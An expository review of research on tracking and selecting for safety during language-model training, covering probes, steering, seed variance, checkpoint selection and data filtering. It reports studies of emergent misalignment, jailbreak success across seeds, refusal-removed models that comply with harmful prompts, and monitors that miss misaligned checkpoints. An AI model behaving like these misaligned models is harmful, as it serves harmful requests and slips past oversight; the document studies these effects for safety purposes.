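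*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that models with similar refusal scores can lose different amounts of refusal in later training. The researchers made six copies of one partly trained OLMo 2 1B checkpoint and trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability. Identical preference training then lowered refusal, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, by 32.2 points in the copy trained on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. A developer who tested after the short fine-tuning would have seen little difference between the two. Adding a round of preference training to the test would have revealed the difference, but would have used more compute per candidate.

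### How a probe works

The remaining substitute is a linear probe, which uses the model's activations instead of its words. To test whether a checkpoint distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, a developer runs perhaps 1,000 of each through it and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token.

The probe multiplies each number in a request's activations by a weight and adds up the results, giving one score per request. Fitting the probe means finding weights that give harmful requests high scores and harmless ones low scores. Logistic regression does this by repeatedly adjusting the weights. A simpler method averages the activations for harmful requests, subtracts the average for harmless ones and uses the difference as the weights. This difference is also a direction in the activation space. Neither method changes the checkpoint.

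The developer then scores requests that were not used in the fitting. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can stay high from one checkpoint to the next even though the probe may need a new threshold for raising an alarm.

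A high AUROC doesn't prove that the model represents the concept, because the probe may have found some other difference between the two sets of text. One check is to repeat the procedure on an untrained network with random weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and a set of true and false statements about animals. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1.0 on the trained one, so the probes were relying on something the model had learned in training.

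Many safety datasets would probably fail this check, because the words alone are enough to predict the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that probes on some public datasets were already close to their best performance after 32 labelled examples. They built six harder datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the harmless one asks about stage money.

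On these datasets, the quality of a probe depends on the model as well as the labels. For true and false statements, with a million labels, the probe's error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the error was close to

0.15 × N^(−0.22),

so doubling the model's size cut the error by about 14%. The smallest model needed about 8,200 labels for its probe to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while the largest needed 240. If half-trained models resemble small ones in this respect, a developer with few labels will underestimate what they know.

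### What probes find during pretraining

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early and extensive attempt to follow safety concepts through pretraining. They fitted probes at all 32 layers of 360 checkpoints of Amber, an openly documented 7B model. The probes covered truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and robustness to typing errors. Accuracy rose during an initial phase of pretraining and then fluctuated. It was highest in the middle layers. The concepts became linearly separable early on, meaning that a weighted sum of activations could separate, for example, true statements from false ones.

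Some of that early accuracy may have come from surface features. To test robustness, Qian and colleagues changed the case of 5% of the letters in a sentence. A probe can probably detect stray capitals even if the model has no useful concept of robustness.

Their steering experiments are stronger evidence, because they tested whether the directions had an effect. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations as it generates text. Qian and colleagues took a truthfulness direction from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to AmberChat, the chat model later made from the same run. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 0.37 to 0.68. A direction taken from AmberChat itself raised it to 0.66.

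The halfway direction therefore still worked after the rest of pretraining and the chat training. But AmberChat scored only 0.37 without help, even though its activations had distinguished true from false since the middle of pretraining.

Steering with the truthfulness direction also lowered the MMLU score from 0.366 to 0.336. A halfway direction for avoiding stereotypes improved the stereotype score from 0.54 to 0.58 but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.37 to 0.29. These losses come from altering a finished model while it runs, so they aren't estimates of the losses from selecting a checkpoint.

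Later work with the OLMo models found some traits even earlier in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from Olmo 3 checkpoints and used them to steer the finished Instruct model. Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of the training tokens. They may form sooner than that, but the text generated by earlier checkpoints was too incoherent for the method to work.

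*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) gives a fuller curve for detecting harmful content across checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, using a classifier that reads activations from several layers. The scores below are average F1, which combines the share of harmful texts the classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

| Tokens processed | Average F1 |
|---|---|
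| 1 billion | 50.1 |
| 5 billion | 54.2 |
| 13 billion | 64.5 |
| 42 billion | 72.1 |
| 210 billion | 76.9 |
| 839 billion | 78.4 |
| 5,000 billion (base model) | 80.0 |
| Instruct model | 90.2 |

Almost three quarters of the rise during pretraining came in the first 1% of tokens. Two checkpoints from the second half of pretraining would differ very little on this measure, so it would help little in choosing between them. Post-training then added ten points, more than the last 99% of pretraining did.

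### When the probe reads words instead of harm

In a technical report on the discussion site LessWrong, Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace examined how much of such early success is real. They used 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the random starting weights to the finished Instruct model. For seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and financial crime, they took harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The direction for each kind of harm was the difference between the average activations on the harmful and harmless prompts.

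AUROC was very high even near the random starting weights. A network can't have learned to represent harm by that point, so the result casts doubt on the test. Every word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble those lists without erasing the differences between them. If certain words are common in the harmful prompts and rare in the harmless ones, a probe can learn to detect those words. It will then score well at every checkpoint, regardless of what the model has learned.

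Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. At some early checkpoints, AUROC for some kinds of harm fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations, it stayed near 1 even before training, when the model's weights were random, so the rewritten prompts still contained some cue that distinguished the harmful ones.

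The most convincing results came from prompts in which other researchers had replaced the harmful content with something benign but kept the sentence structure. On these prompts, AUROC was near chance at the start and rose more or less steadily through training. When the harmless versions were also phrased differently, AUROC was again high early in training. The label can therefore be predicted from sentence structure as well as from vocabulary.

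A developer who uses an unmatched dataset to compare half-trained models could easily conclude that all of them recognise harm, because word cues in the dataset would hide any differences in what the models had learned. Subtracting the untrained network's score doesn't fully solve this, since later checkpoints may use the same cues differently.

How early a probe can detect a concept also depends on the kind of concept. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that probes could identify morally loaded words at training step 1,000, but moral meaning that depends on how words combine only at step 5,000. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that a small one-layer network suddenly developed a linear distinction between true and false long after it had memorised the facts. The distinction appeared later when false statements were rarer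 in the training data, and not at all when there were none. A checkpoint can therefore have learned many facts without yet having a general direction that separates true statements from false ones.

Young's geometric theory of the alignment tax left open whether directions settle early. Maruyama and Pace compared checkpoints and found that the relations among the seven kinds of harm changed most before step 100,000 and much less afterwards. The directions themselves kept turning, with sharper changes between phases of training and the largest between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a harm probe fitted halfway through pretraining will work correctly on the assistant.

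Steering showed the same progression. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the Instruct model incoherent or failed to control its refusals. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest, predictable effects, and those from post-trained checkpoints had much stronger ones. Pushing activations towards harmfulness made the model refuse far more, sometimes almost always, apparently because it mistook harmless prompts for harmful ones. Pushing them away from harmfulness lowered refusals only slightly from about 31%, so recognising harm is evidently only part of what makes a model refuse.

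### Models that know about harm and comply anyway

Comparisons between finished models show that knowledge and behaviour are only loosely connected. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how clearly the activations of 14 models distinguished harmful content and how often the models complied with 20 harmful prompts. Models with a clearer distinction complied less, with a correlation of −0.55, but the rank correlation was −0.42, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 14 models. A version of Gemma 2 9B modified to remove its tendency to refuse still distinguished harmful content well but complied with every prompt.

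Models can also behave alike but differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models at three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned to comply with 1,000 harmful requests and then received the same safety training. Both ended with attack success rates near zero on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

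Yang and colleagues then looked for traces of the harmful training. They translated the activations at a middle layer into the 20 best-fitting words from the model's vocabulary, then used a language model to identify which of those words named a harmful goal or method relevant to the request. For instance, the words for one 4B model included "phishing" while it was refusing a request to deceive someone.

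Models with the harmful history had more such words on average at all three sizes, but the gap was small. It was largest in the 4B models, at 0.106 words per 20-word reading, or about one extra word in every nine or ten readings. The result also depends on the translation method. In a check on one training run per size, a simpler method showed almost no gap in the 0.5B models. When the researchers trained both members of each pair on harmful examples again, the one with the harmful history became unsafe faster at first.

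The models in each pair would have looked equally good on refusal tests alone. The word count may not help a developer choose between them either, because in the main comparison the same harmful training could explain both the extra words and the faster relapse. The models in each pair also differ in their fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether differences from early pretraining would be as visible.

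### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are short, so researchers can test many checkpoints and see when a safety property changes. Most of this work is about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics.

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) found that misalignment began very early in fine-tuning in one setting (*Emergent Misalignment*, slides from a workshop at the ICLR machine learning conference). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on normal, mildly bad or strongly bad examples in medicine and mathematics, and tested it every two steps. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for "evil", meaning an intention to harm or manipulate. In the medical runs with bad examples, the score began to rise at steps 14 to 16, 3–4% of the way through training. By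 step 20 it had reached 31 with the mildly bad examples and 47 with the strongly bad ones. It stayed near zero with the normal examples.

In the mathematics runs, by contrast, onset came at steps 160 to 186, and even then the evil scores remained below 1. The 3–4% figure therefore applies only to medical data and one model, trained with LoRA, a low-compute method that adjusts a small set of added weights.

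Park and colleagues also propose invented facts as an early warning of evil answers. They claim a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, but the steps they report give a lead of six or seven. Invented facts began increasing at step 2 and evil answers between steps 14 and 16, with a checkpoint every two steps.

Even when misalignment appears early, developers can sometimes avoid it without losing skill. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a model that was misaligned after 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. Stopping at step 8 preserved its performance on the task and kept it aligned. In other cases developers would have had to stop after 75–87% of the progress on the task. These results directly measure how much skill developers lose by choosing an earlier, safer checkpoint, although the lost skill is the narrow one that the fine-tuning taught.

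Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, offer a method that takes less compute than questioning every checkpoint at length. Before fine-tuning, they find seven directions in the model's activations, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten fine-tuning steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations and record how far the average has moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these seven movements, and the method raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

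The test covered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets not used to build the monitor. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were above the 6% line. The monitor missed four of those and raised five false alarms, all in runs that later crossed the line. Seven random directions missed 44% of the checkpoints above the line, and a monitor based on training loss missed 47%.

But the monitor mostly detected misalignment that was already there. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before they did, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The average lead was 0.4 steps. The monitor would still save a developer testing time.

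It also transferred poorly in several cases. Applied without recalibration to a 14B Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, and after recalibration it still missed 16%. It failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring started. Using it in pretraining would be even harder, because the method finds its directions by giving the model contrasting instructions, such as to be safe or to ignore safety, and a half-trained base model doesn't reliably follow them.

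### Does an early score predict the final one?

Testing directly whether a safety property shows in an unfinished model requires measuring it partway through training and again at the end. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports such measurements for two post-training branches of Olmo 3 7B, Instruct and Think. The Instruct model was safer both after supervised fine-tuning and at the end, but its lead shrank from 5.9 to 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and from 9.0 to 5.5 on AILuminate. With only two models, which also had different later training, this can't establish a correlation between early and final safety.

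*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test of a different property, memorisation. Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training data, including personal information, and the researchers wanted to know whether a developer could detect this early enough to abandon a run. They used Pythia, a series of models with public checkpoints, and counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

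The measurements cover only passages that the earliest checkpoint had already processed. In the results below for the 12-billion-parameter model, precision is the share of a checkpoint's memorised passages that the finished model had also memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised passages that the checkpoint had already memorised.

| Training completed | Precision | Recall |
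|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

A developer who finds that a model has memorised a sensitive passage 16% of the way through training can be fairly sure that the finished model will have memorised it too. But a check at that point misses half of what the finished model will memorise, so the developer can't conclude from an early pass that a passage won't be memorised later. Catching 90% requires waiting until more than 80% of training is done.

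The pattern may be reversed for harmful answers. Olmo 3's base model did badly on SORRY-Bench but its finished assistants did well, so the early result was a poor predictor of the later ones. Researchers have to test separately for each safety property whether early results predict final ones.

Testing a smaller, fully trained model is another way to predict memorisation. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, states that intermediate checkpoints predict it better. The figures in the 2023 preprint seem to contradict this. A finished 6.9B model, which takes about 58% of the compute of the 12B model, identified 79.5% of the passages that the 12B model memorised, while the 12B model's own checkpoint at 58% identified 71.1%. The two comparisons may have used different sets of passages, so they don't settle which method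 predicts better.

Memorisation results also don't show what a developer gives up by selecting the safest run. Calculating that requires a correlation across runs, showing whether those that memorise least at 16% of training also memorise least at the end, but the results only show which passages one run will memorise. Early checkpoints could miss half the passages in every run and still rank the runs perfectly. Biderman, Khan and colleagues note that developers can already forecast a model's training loss quite well, but describe extending such forecasts to safety-relevant behaviour as a remaining challenge.

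## Selection experiments: choosing among runs and checkpoints

Choosing the safest run or checkpoint helps only if the candidates differ in safety and the test can detect the difference. If they are nearly identical, the choice can't improve safety or reduce capability by much.

### How far identically trained models differ

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much safety depends on the seed. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a source of text plus the choices made in filtering and mixing it, and its three runs differ only in their seeds. The researchers gave two copies of each base model the same safety post-training, changing only the order of the examples between copies, which produced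 150 models. They then collected 20 answers per model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards.

The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide, at 12–70%, 16–59% and 11–37% respectively.

A developer who has already settled on a recipe can still gain safety by choosing among seeds, because about 63% of the variance within a recipe (32 of the remaining 51 points) comes from the pretraining run. The rest comes from post-training, so no test of the base model can predict it. Even a perfect test would therefore correlate at only about 0.79, the square root of 0.63, with the safety of one assistant made from that model. Using it to choose the safest of three seeds would raise final safety by at most 0.85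 × 0.79 = 0.67 standard deviations. Choosing by a test halfway through pretraining would probably gain less.

Models with similar averages can also fail on different requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues compared models prompt by prompt, correcting for the randomness of sampled answers. The correlation was 0.984 between two post-trained copies of one base model, 0.811 between models from different seeds of the same recipe, and 0.779 between models from different recipes. The recipe therefore has only a small effect on which requests a model fails on, although it has a large effect on how often the model fails.

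A narrow safety test is a risky way to choose between runs, because the most effective attack often differs between pretraining seeds. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on another in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. If a developer searches for a strong attack on one candidate and then uses it to compare all of them, that candidate will tend to look worst. Models from different seeds still share many weaknesses. On the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most often, a model from another seed failed only about 7% less often.

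A seed doesn't fully determine a run either. Chang, Kuo and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, data and starting weights. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models from different seeds were. The likely cause is tiny numerical differences in the computations, which grow over a long run. A developer who deletes a safe checkpoint therefore can't count on recreating it by rerunning training with the same seed.

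Shares of variance don't show how many points separate two seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions that contained no safety questions. They used five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They measured harmfulness as the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests that a model fulfils. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama models scored between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed.

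That nine-point range probably overstates the usual effect of a seed, because it is the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes. The models also sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the same model can answer differently each time. With 440 requests and scores near 0.78, sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to two points, and five tests of a single model might span as much as 4.6 points. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination. Picking the best seed would have helped, but not enough to undo that harm.

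### When to compare seeds

If runs drift apart and later come back together, an early comparison may exaggerate their final differences. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using the public Pythia models. They measured the difference between two seeds' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

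KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)].

Here p and q are the probabilities the two models give to each possible next token, and the sum covers all tokens. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If one model gives two possible words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09.

The seeds went through four phases:

| Training step | Predictions of different seeds | What the models are doing |
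|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Similar | Giving all tokens nearly equal probability |
| 16–256 | Become more alike | Learning how common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Diverge sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Slowly converge again in larger models | Making better use of earlier text |

Before step 256, the seeds differ little because the models have learned hardly anything beyond word frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they differ a lot, but the differences are changing quickly. A developer should probably wait for this phase to end, which in these models happened less than 2% of the way through the 128,000 steps that Fehlauer and colleagues followed. Even then, an early gap between seeds may shrink, especially in larger models, which converged faster, while the smallest models never converged again.

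Runs with different seeds converged in their predictions for common words and grammatical words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start. Knowledge of dangerous subjects probably depends heavily on rare technical words, so runs could still differ in that knowledge even when their overall predictions look alike.

These results concern next-token predictions in small models, and the researchers caution that the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases. Differences in safety can last to the end of pretraining. In Chang, Kuo and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between copies of one base model exceeded the correlation between seeds by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The gap was smallest in the largest models, but three sizes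 are too few to show whether it shrinks as models grow.

### Is the apparent winner better?

A developer who tests many checkpoints and keeps the highest scorer is partly selecting for luck. Each score depends on both the model's ability and chance, such as whether the test happens to contain questions it can answer. The top scorer has usually had better luck than the others, so its score will usually drop on new questions.

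*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured this effect in task accuracy. The original set contained 75 completed runs that fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and common-sense questions, with 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points, which suggests that choosing carefully should help.

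To test this, they randomly split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared.

In their main experiments, they chose checkpoints using validation questions and then tested them on new ones. They compared three ways of choosing. The first picks the checkpoint with the most correct answers. The second picks the checkpoint that most often matches the most common answer across all checkpoints, which requires no answer key. The third picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the one that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers. The table shows the results of choosing by correct answers on all the validation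 questions.

| Experiment | Gain over choosing by loss (points) | Gain over the last checkpoint (points) | 95% interval for the gain over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 60 runs | +0.71 | +0.01 | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Common sense, 12 new runs | +1.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 to +0.22 |
| Mathematics with more validation questions, 12 runs | +0.45 | +0.35 | −0.36 to +1.34 |

Choosing by agreement gave a similar result in the main mathematics experiment, with a gain of 0.15 points over the last checkpoint and an interval from −0.08 to +0.37. Increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to about 300 raised the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint by about 0.3 points under both rules, but this only made it roughly as accurate as the last checkpoint.

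All of these intervals include zero, so Chang, Zhang and Wu rightly treat the gain over the last checkpoint as inconclusive. A real gain of a few tenths of a point would also fit the data. Results varied across the 19 mathematics configurations, with choosing by correct answers beating the last checkpoint in nine and losing to it in ten. Choosing by loss was worse than not choosing at all, by 0.70 points in the main experiment. A poor selection signal can therefore lower capability even when the developer is trying to raise it.

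Luck also affects safety scores. Suppose ten checkpoints all comply with 10% of harmful requests in the long run, and a developer tests each on a different random set of 100. The standard deviation of a score is three points, so the best of the ten will appear to comply with about 5.4%. Using the same requests for every checkpoint usually reduces this error, because an unusually easy or hard set shifts all the scores in a similar way. The developer still needs fresh requests to measure how safe the chosen checkpoint is.

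The last checkpoint may not do as well on safety as it does on mathematics. Fine-tuning on mathematics aims to improve mathematical ability, so the last checkpoint should be among the best at it. Further training doesn't tend to improve safety unless safety is part of its objective, and even then it sometimes doesn't.

In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) found that the last checkpoint of a training run meant to improve safety was not the safest. They trained models to have similar internal activations for actions that people judge to be morally similar. Throughout the training of Qwen3-8B, they measured how closely the similarities between activations matched the similarities between human judgements. Across 20 checkpoints and the original model, this match explained 86% of the variation in attack success rate on HarmBench.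 Late in training, the match weakened and attacks succeeded more often.

Li and colleagues chose their checkpoint by this internal match on held-out moral judgements and kept the safety benchmarks for the final test. Selection on HarmBench therefore didn't inflate the checkpoint's drop in attack success, from 26.2% to 14.7%. Across the four models they trained this way, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by at most 1.87 points, but the three Qwen models refused more harmless requests. The 86% figure comes from successive checkpoints of one run, which are not independent, so the same score may not rank separate runs correctly.

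### A worked case: SafeBranch

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that processes images and text to do simulated household tasks safely, for example by turning off an electric fan before wiping it with a wet towel. When the model did something unsafe, the researchers rewound the simulation to the step responsible. Another model gave feedback, which the first model used to propose a safer action. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the safe actions, and after that to prefer them to the unsafe ones. They removed the feedback from the training data so the model had to learn to act safely without it.

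The researchers tested checkpoints on 32 tasks and kept the one that completed the most tasks safely. Before training, the model completed 65.6% of the 32 tasks but safely completed only 3.1% of the 32. The last column below shows safe completions as a share of all completions.

| Checkpoint (step) | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | Safe share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 59.4% | 28.1% | 47% |
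| 50 | 58.1% | 16.1% | 28% |
| 70 | 55.2% | 13.8% | 25% |
| 90 | 63.3% | 10.0% | 16% |
| 110 | 51.7% | 13.8% | 27% |
| 130 | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23% |
| 150 | 31.0% | 3.4% | 11% |

Choosing the safest checkpoint, at step 30, had little effect on capability within this run. Only the step 90 checkpoint completed more tasks, by about one task in 32, and it completed far fewer of them safely. A developer who kept the last checkpoint would have lost nearly all the safety gained by step 30 and almost half of the task success at that step.

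Safety also rose and fell in a version trained only on preferences. Its safe completion rate was 3.1% at step 30, 18.8% at step 50, 15.6% at step 70 and 25.0% at step 90, then fell to 18.8%. Some of this movement may be noise, because there were only 32 tasks and each one moves the score by about 3.1 points. The best checkpoint of the full method completed nine tasks safely, compared with eight for preferences alone and seven for imitation alone. With nine successes in 32, the 95% interval is about 16% to 45%, so these results can't establish which method is best.

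Lee and colleagues also used the same 32 tasks to choose each checkpoint and to report its main score, and trained each version with one seed. The 28.1% is therefore probably somewhat too high. The improvement over the untrained model is much better supported, because it also appeared on two larger sets of modified tasks that were not used to choose checkpoints. Safe completion rose from 5.1% to 35.5% on one set and from 4.8% to 46.9% on the other. Imitation alone reached 34.7% and 43.4%, so the full method added little.

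The larger sets also give a better estimate of the capability loss. Overall task completion fell from 89.9% to 81.9% on one and from 80.3% to 69.4% on the other. These losses come from the whole procedure, including the safety training, and can't be attributed to the choice of checkpoint.

### Choosing on two conditions

In SafeBranch, the safest checkpoint was also one of the most capable. When the safest checkpoint isn't among the most capable, a developer needs a rule for weighing safety against capability.

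In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a rule for models that control a simulated robot arm. The researchers wanted each model to stop doing one prohibited task and keep its other skills. A checkpoint qualified if it completed the prohibited task in at most 10% of trials and its success rate on permitted tasks fell by no more than ten percentage points. They chose the qualifying checkpoint with the highest success rate on permitted tasks.

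The next table compares two training methods on tasks that involve putting an object in a basket. Refusal training teaches the arm to return to its starting position, while SAFI, the researchers' own method, teaches it to hold still and keep its grip. The original model completed 94.2% of permitted tasks.

| Method and checkpoint | Prohibited task prevented | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
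| Refusal training, step 100 | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| Refusal training, step 200 | 98.7% | 64.2% |
| Refusal training, step 300 | 98.6% | 74.7% |
| SAFI, step 100 | 4.0% | 89.2% |
| SAFI, step 200 | 99.7% | 86.7% |
| SAFI, step 300 | 99.0% | 93.6% |

Choosing checkpoints only for safety would select step 100 for refusal training and step 200 for SAFI. Compared with step 300, each choice would prevent the prohibited task 0.7 points more often, but success on permitted tasks would fall by 47 points for refusal training and 6.9 points for SAFI. Applied to these averages, the two-condition rule selects step 300 of SAFI and rejects every refusal-training checkpoint.

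Liu and colleagues applied the rule to each prohibited task separately, using calibration trials kept separate from the final test. SAFI had a checkpoint that met both conditions for each of the four basket tasks, while refusal training had none for three of them. When no checkpoint met both conditions, they chose the most capable one that met the safety condition or, if none did, the one that completed the prohibited task least often. The rule therefore always selects a model, even when a developer with a firm safety requirement would have to reject every checkpoint.

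Noise is a problem here too. A checkpoint passes if it completes the prohibited task in at most one of ten calibration trials, so one with a true completion rate of 20% would pass 38% of the time. The researchers tested the chosen checkpoint on new starting positions to avoid reporting inflated scores, but this doesn't prevent a weak checkpoint from passing calibration.

The rule also depends on testing the right behaviour. The calibration trials started at the beginning of the prohibited task, but the researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model would stop if it took over partway through. In one experiment, they taught the model to hold still only early in the task, before the arm closed its gripper. The selected checkpoints did not complete the task when they started at the beginning, but when they took over midway, they completed it in 98.7% to 100% of trials. Similarly, a half-trained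 language model could pass a test of simple harmful requests but be unsafe in the longer conversations that matter after release.

A developer could use the same kind of rule for language models, with one limit on attack success rate and another on lost capability. They would also need a limit on over-refusal. Ten points would be a large loss for a general assistant, so the limit on lost capability should probably be much smaller. Half-trained runs have no original model to compare with, but the developer could measure the loss relative to the strongest candidate.

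### The missing experiment

None of these studies selects pretraining runs based on early safety and then finishes both the chosen and the rejected runs. Without that comparison, nobody can measure how much final capability developers lose by selecting this way. Commercial decisions to stop or discard models are unlikely to provide the comparison, since a developer who abandons a run has little reason to pay to finish it.

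In a simple selection experiment, researchers would train many runs that differ only in their seeds, saving checkpoints at, for example, 20% and 50% of pretraining. They would give a copy of each checkpoint the same short post-training and test it for safety, capability and over-refusal. They would then finish every run, give each the same full post-training with at least two seeds, and repeat the measurements with questions and requests not used in the early tests.

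If researchers finished every run, they could test any selection rule afterwards. For example, they could repeatedly draw ten runs at random, pick the one that was safest at the halfway point, and compare its final scores with those of the other nine. The same test would work for picking the most capable run or for a two-condition rule. Researchers could also measure how early safety correlates with final capability and check whether early safety lasts.

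If the true correlation were as weak as −0.2, researchers would need about 190 runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero at the usual 5% significance level. If each run trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, all the runs together would use about as much compute as training one model of that size on 19 trillion tokens. The result might differ for larger models, particularly if runs with different seeds converge more.

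Researchers could begin with the 150 post-trained models that Chang, Kuo and colleagues have published. They would still need to test those models for capability and test earlier checkpoints of the 75 pretraining runs for safety. With only three seeds per recipe, the estimated correlation would have a margin of error of about ±0.28, so the study could detect a large loss of capability but might miss a modest one.

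## Filtering experiments: removing harmful text before training

Several groups have measured what developers lose by filtering harmful documents out of training text. They train one model on ordinary text and an otherwise identical model on a filtered version, then compare the two. Nobody has measured what a developer loses by picking the safest of several pretraining runs.

### How a filter works

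The simplest filter uses a blocklist of terms that are common in harmful documents and rare elsewhere, and removes any document that contains enough of them. It can check billions of documents with very little computation, but it doesn't account for context, so it can remove a vaccine leaflet as well as a paper on making a virus more contagious.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. It gives each document a score, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the filter's recall (the share of harmful documents it removes) but also its false-positive rate (the share of harmless documents it removes).

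O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, combined the two methods to remove text about biological threats. They started with 15,231 research papers on dual-use biology, which could help people fight disease or cause it. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers, then kept only those relevant to biological risk, leaving a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The stricter versions of the filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, while the others sent those documents to a classifier for review.

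For example, a corpus might contain 100 million documents, one million of them harmful. The blocklist flags 98% of the harmful documents and 7.5% of the harmless ones. If the developer also uses the classifier, it confirms 90% of the flagged documents that are harmful and wrongly confirms 10% of those that are harmless.

| | Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 980,000 | 882,000 |
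| Harmful documents left in | 20,000 | 118,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 7.4 million | 0.74 million |
| Share of the corpus removed | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Share of removed documents that are harmful | 12% | 54% |

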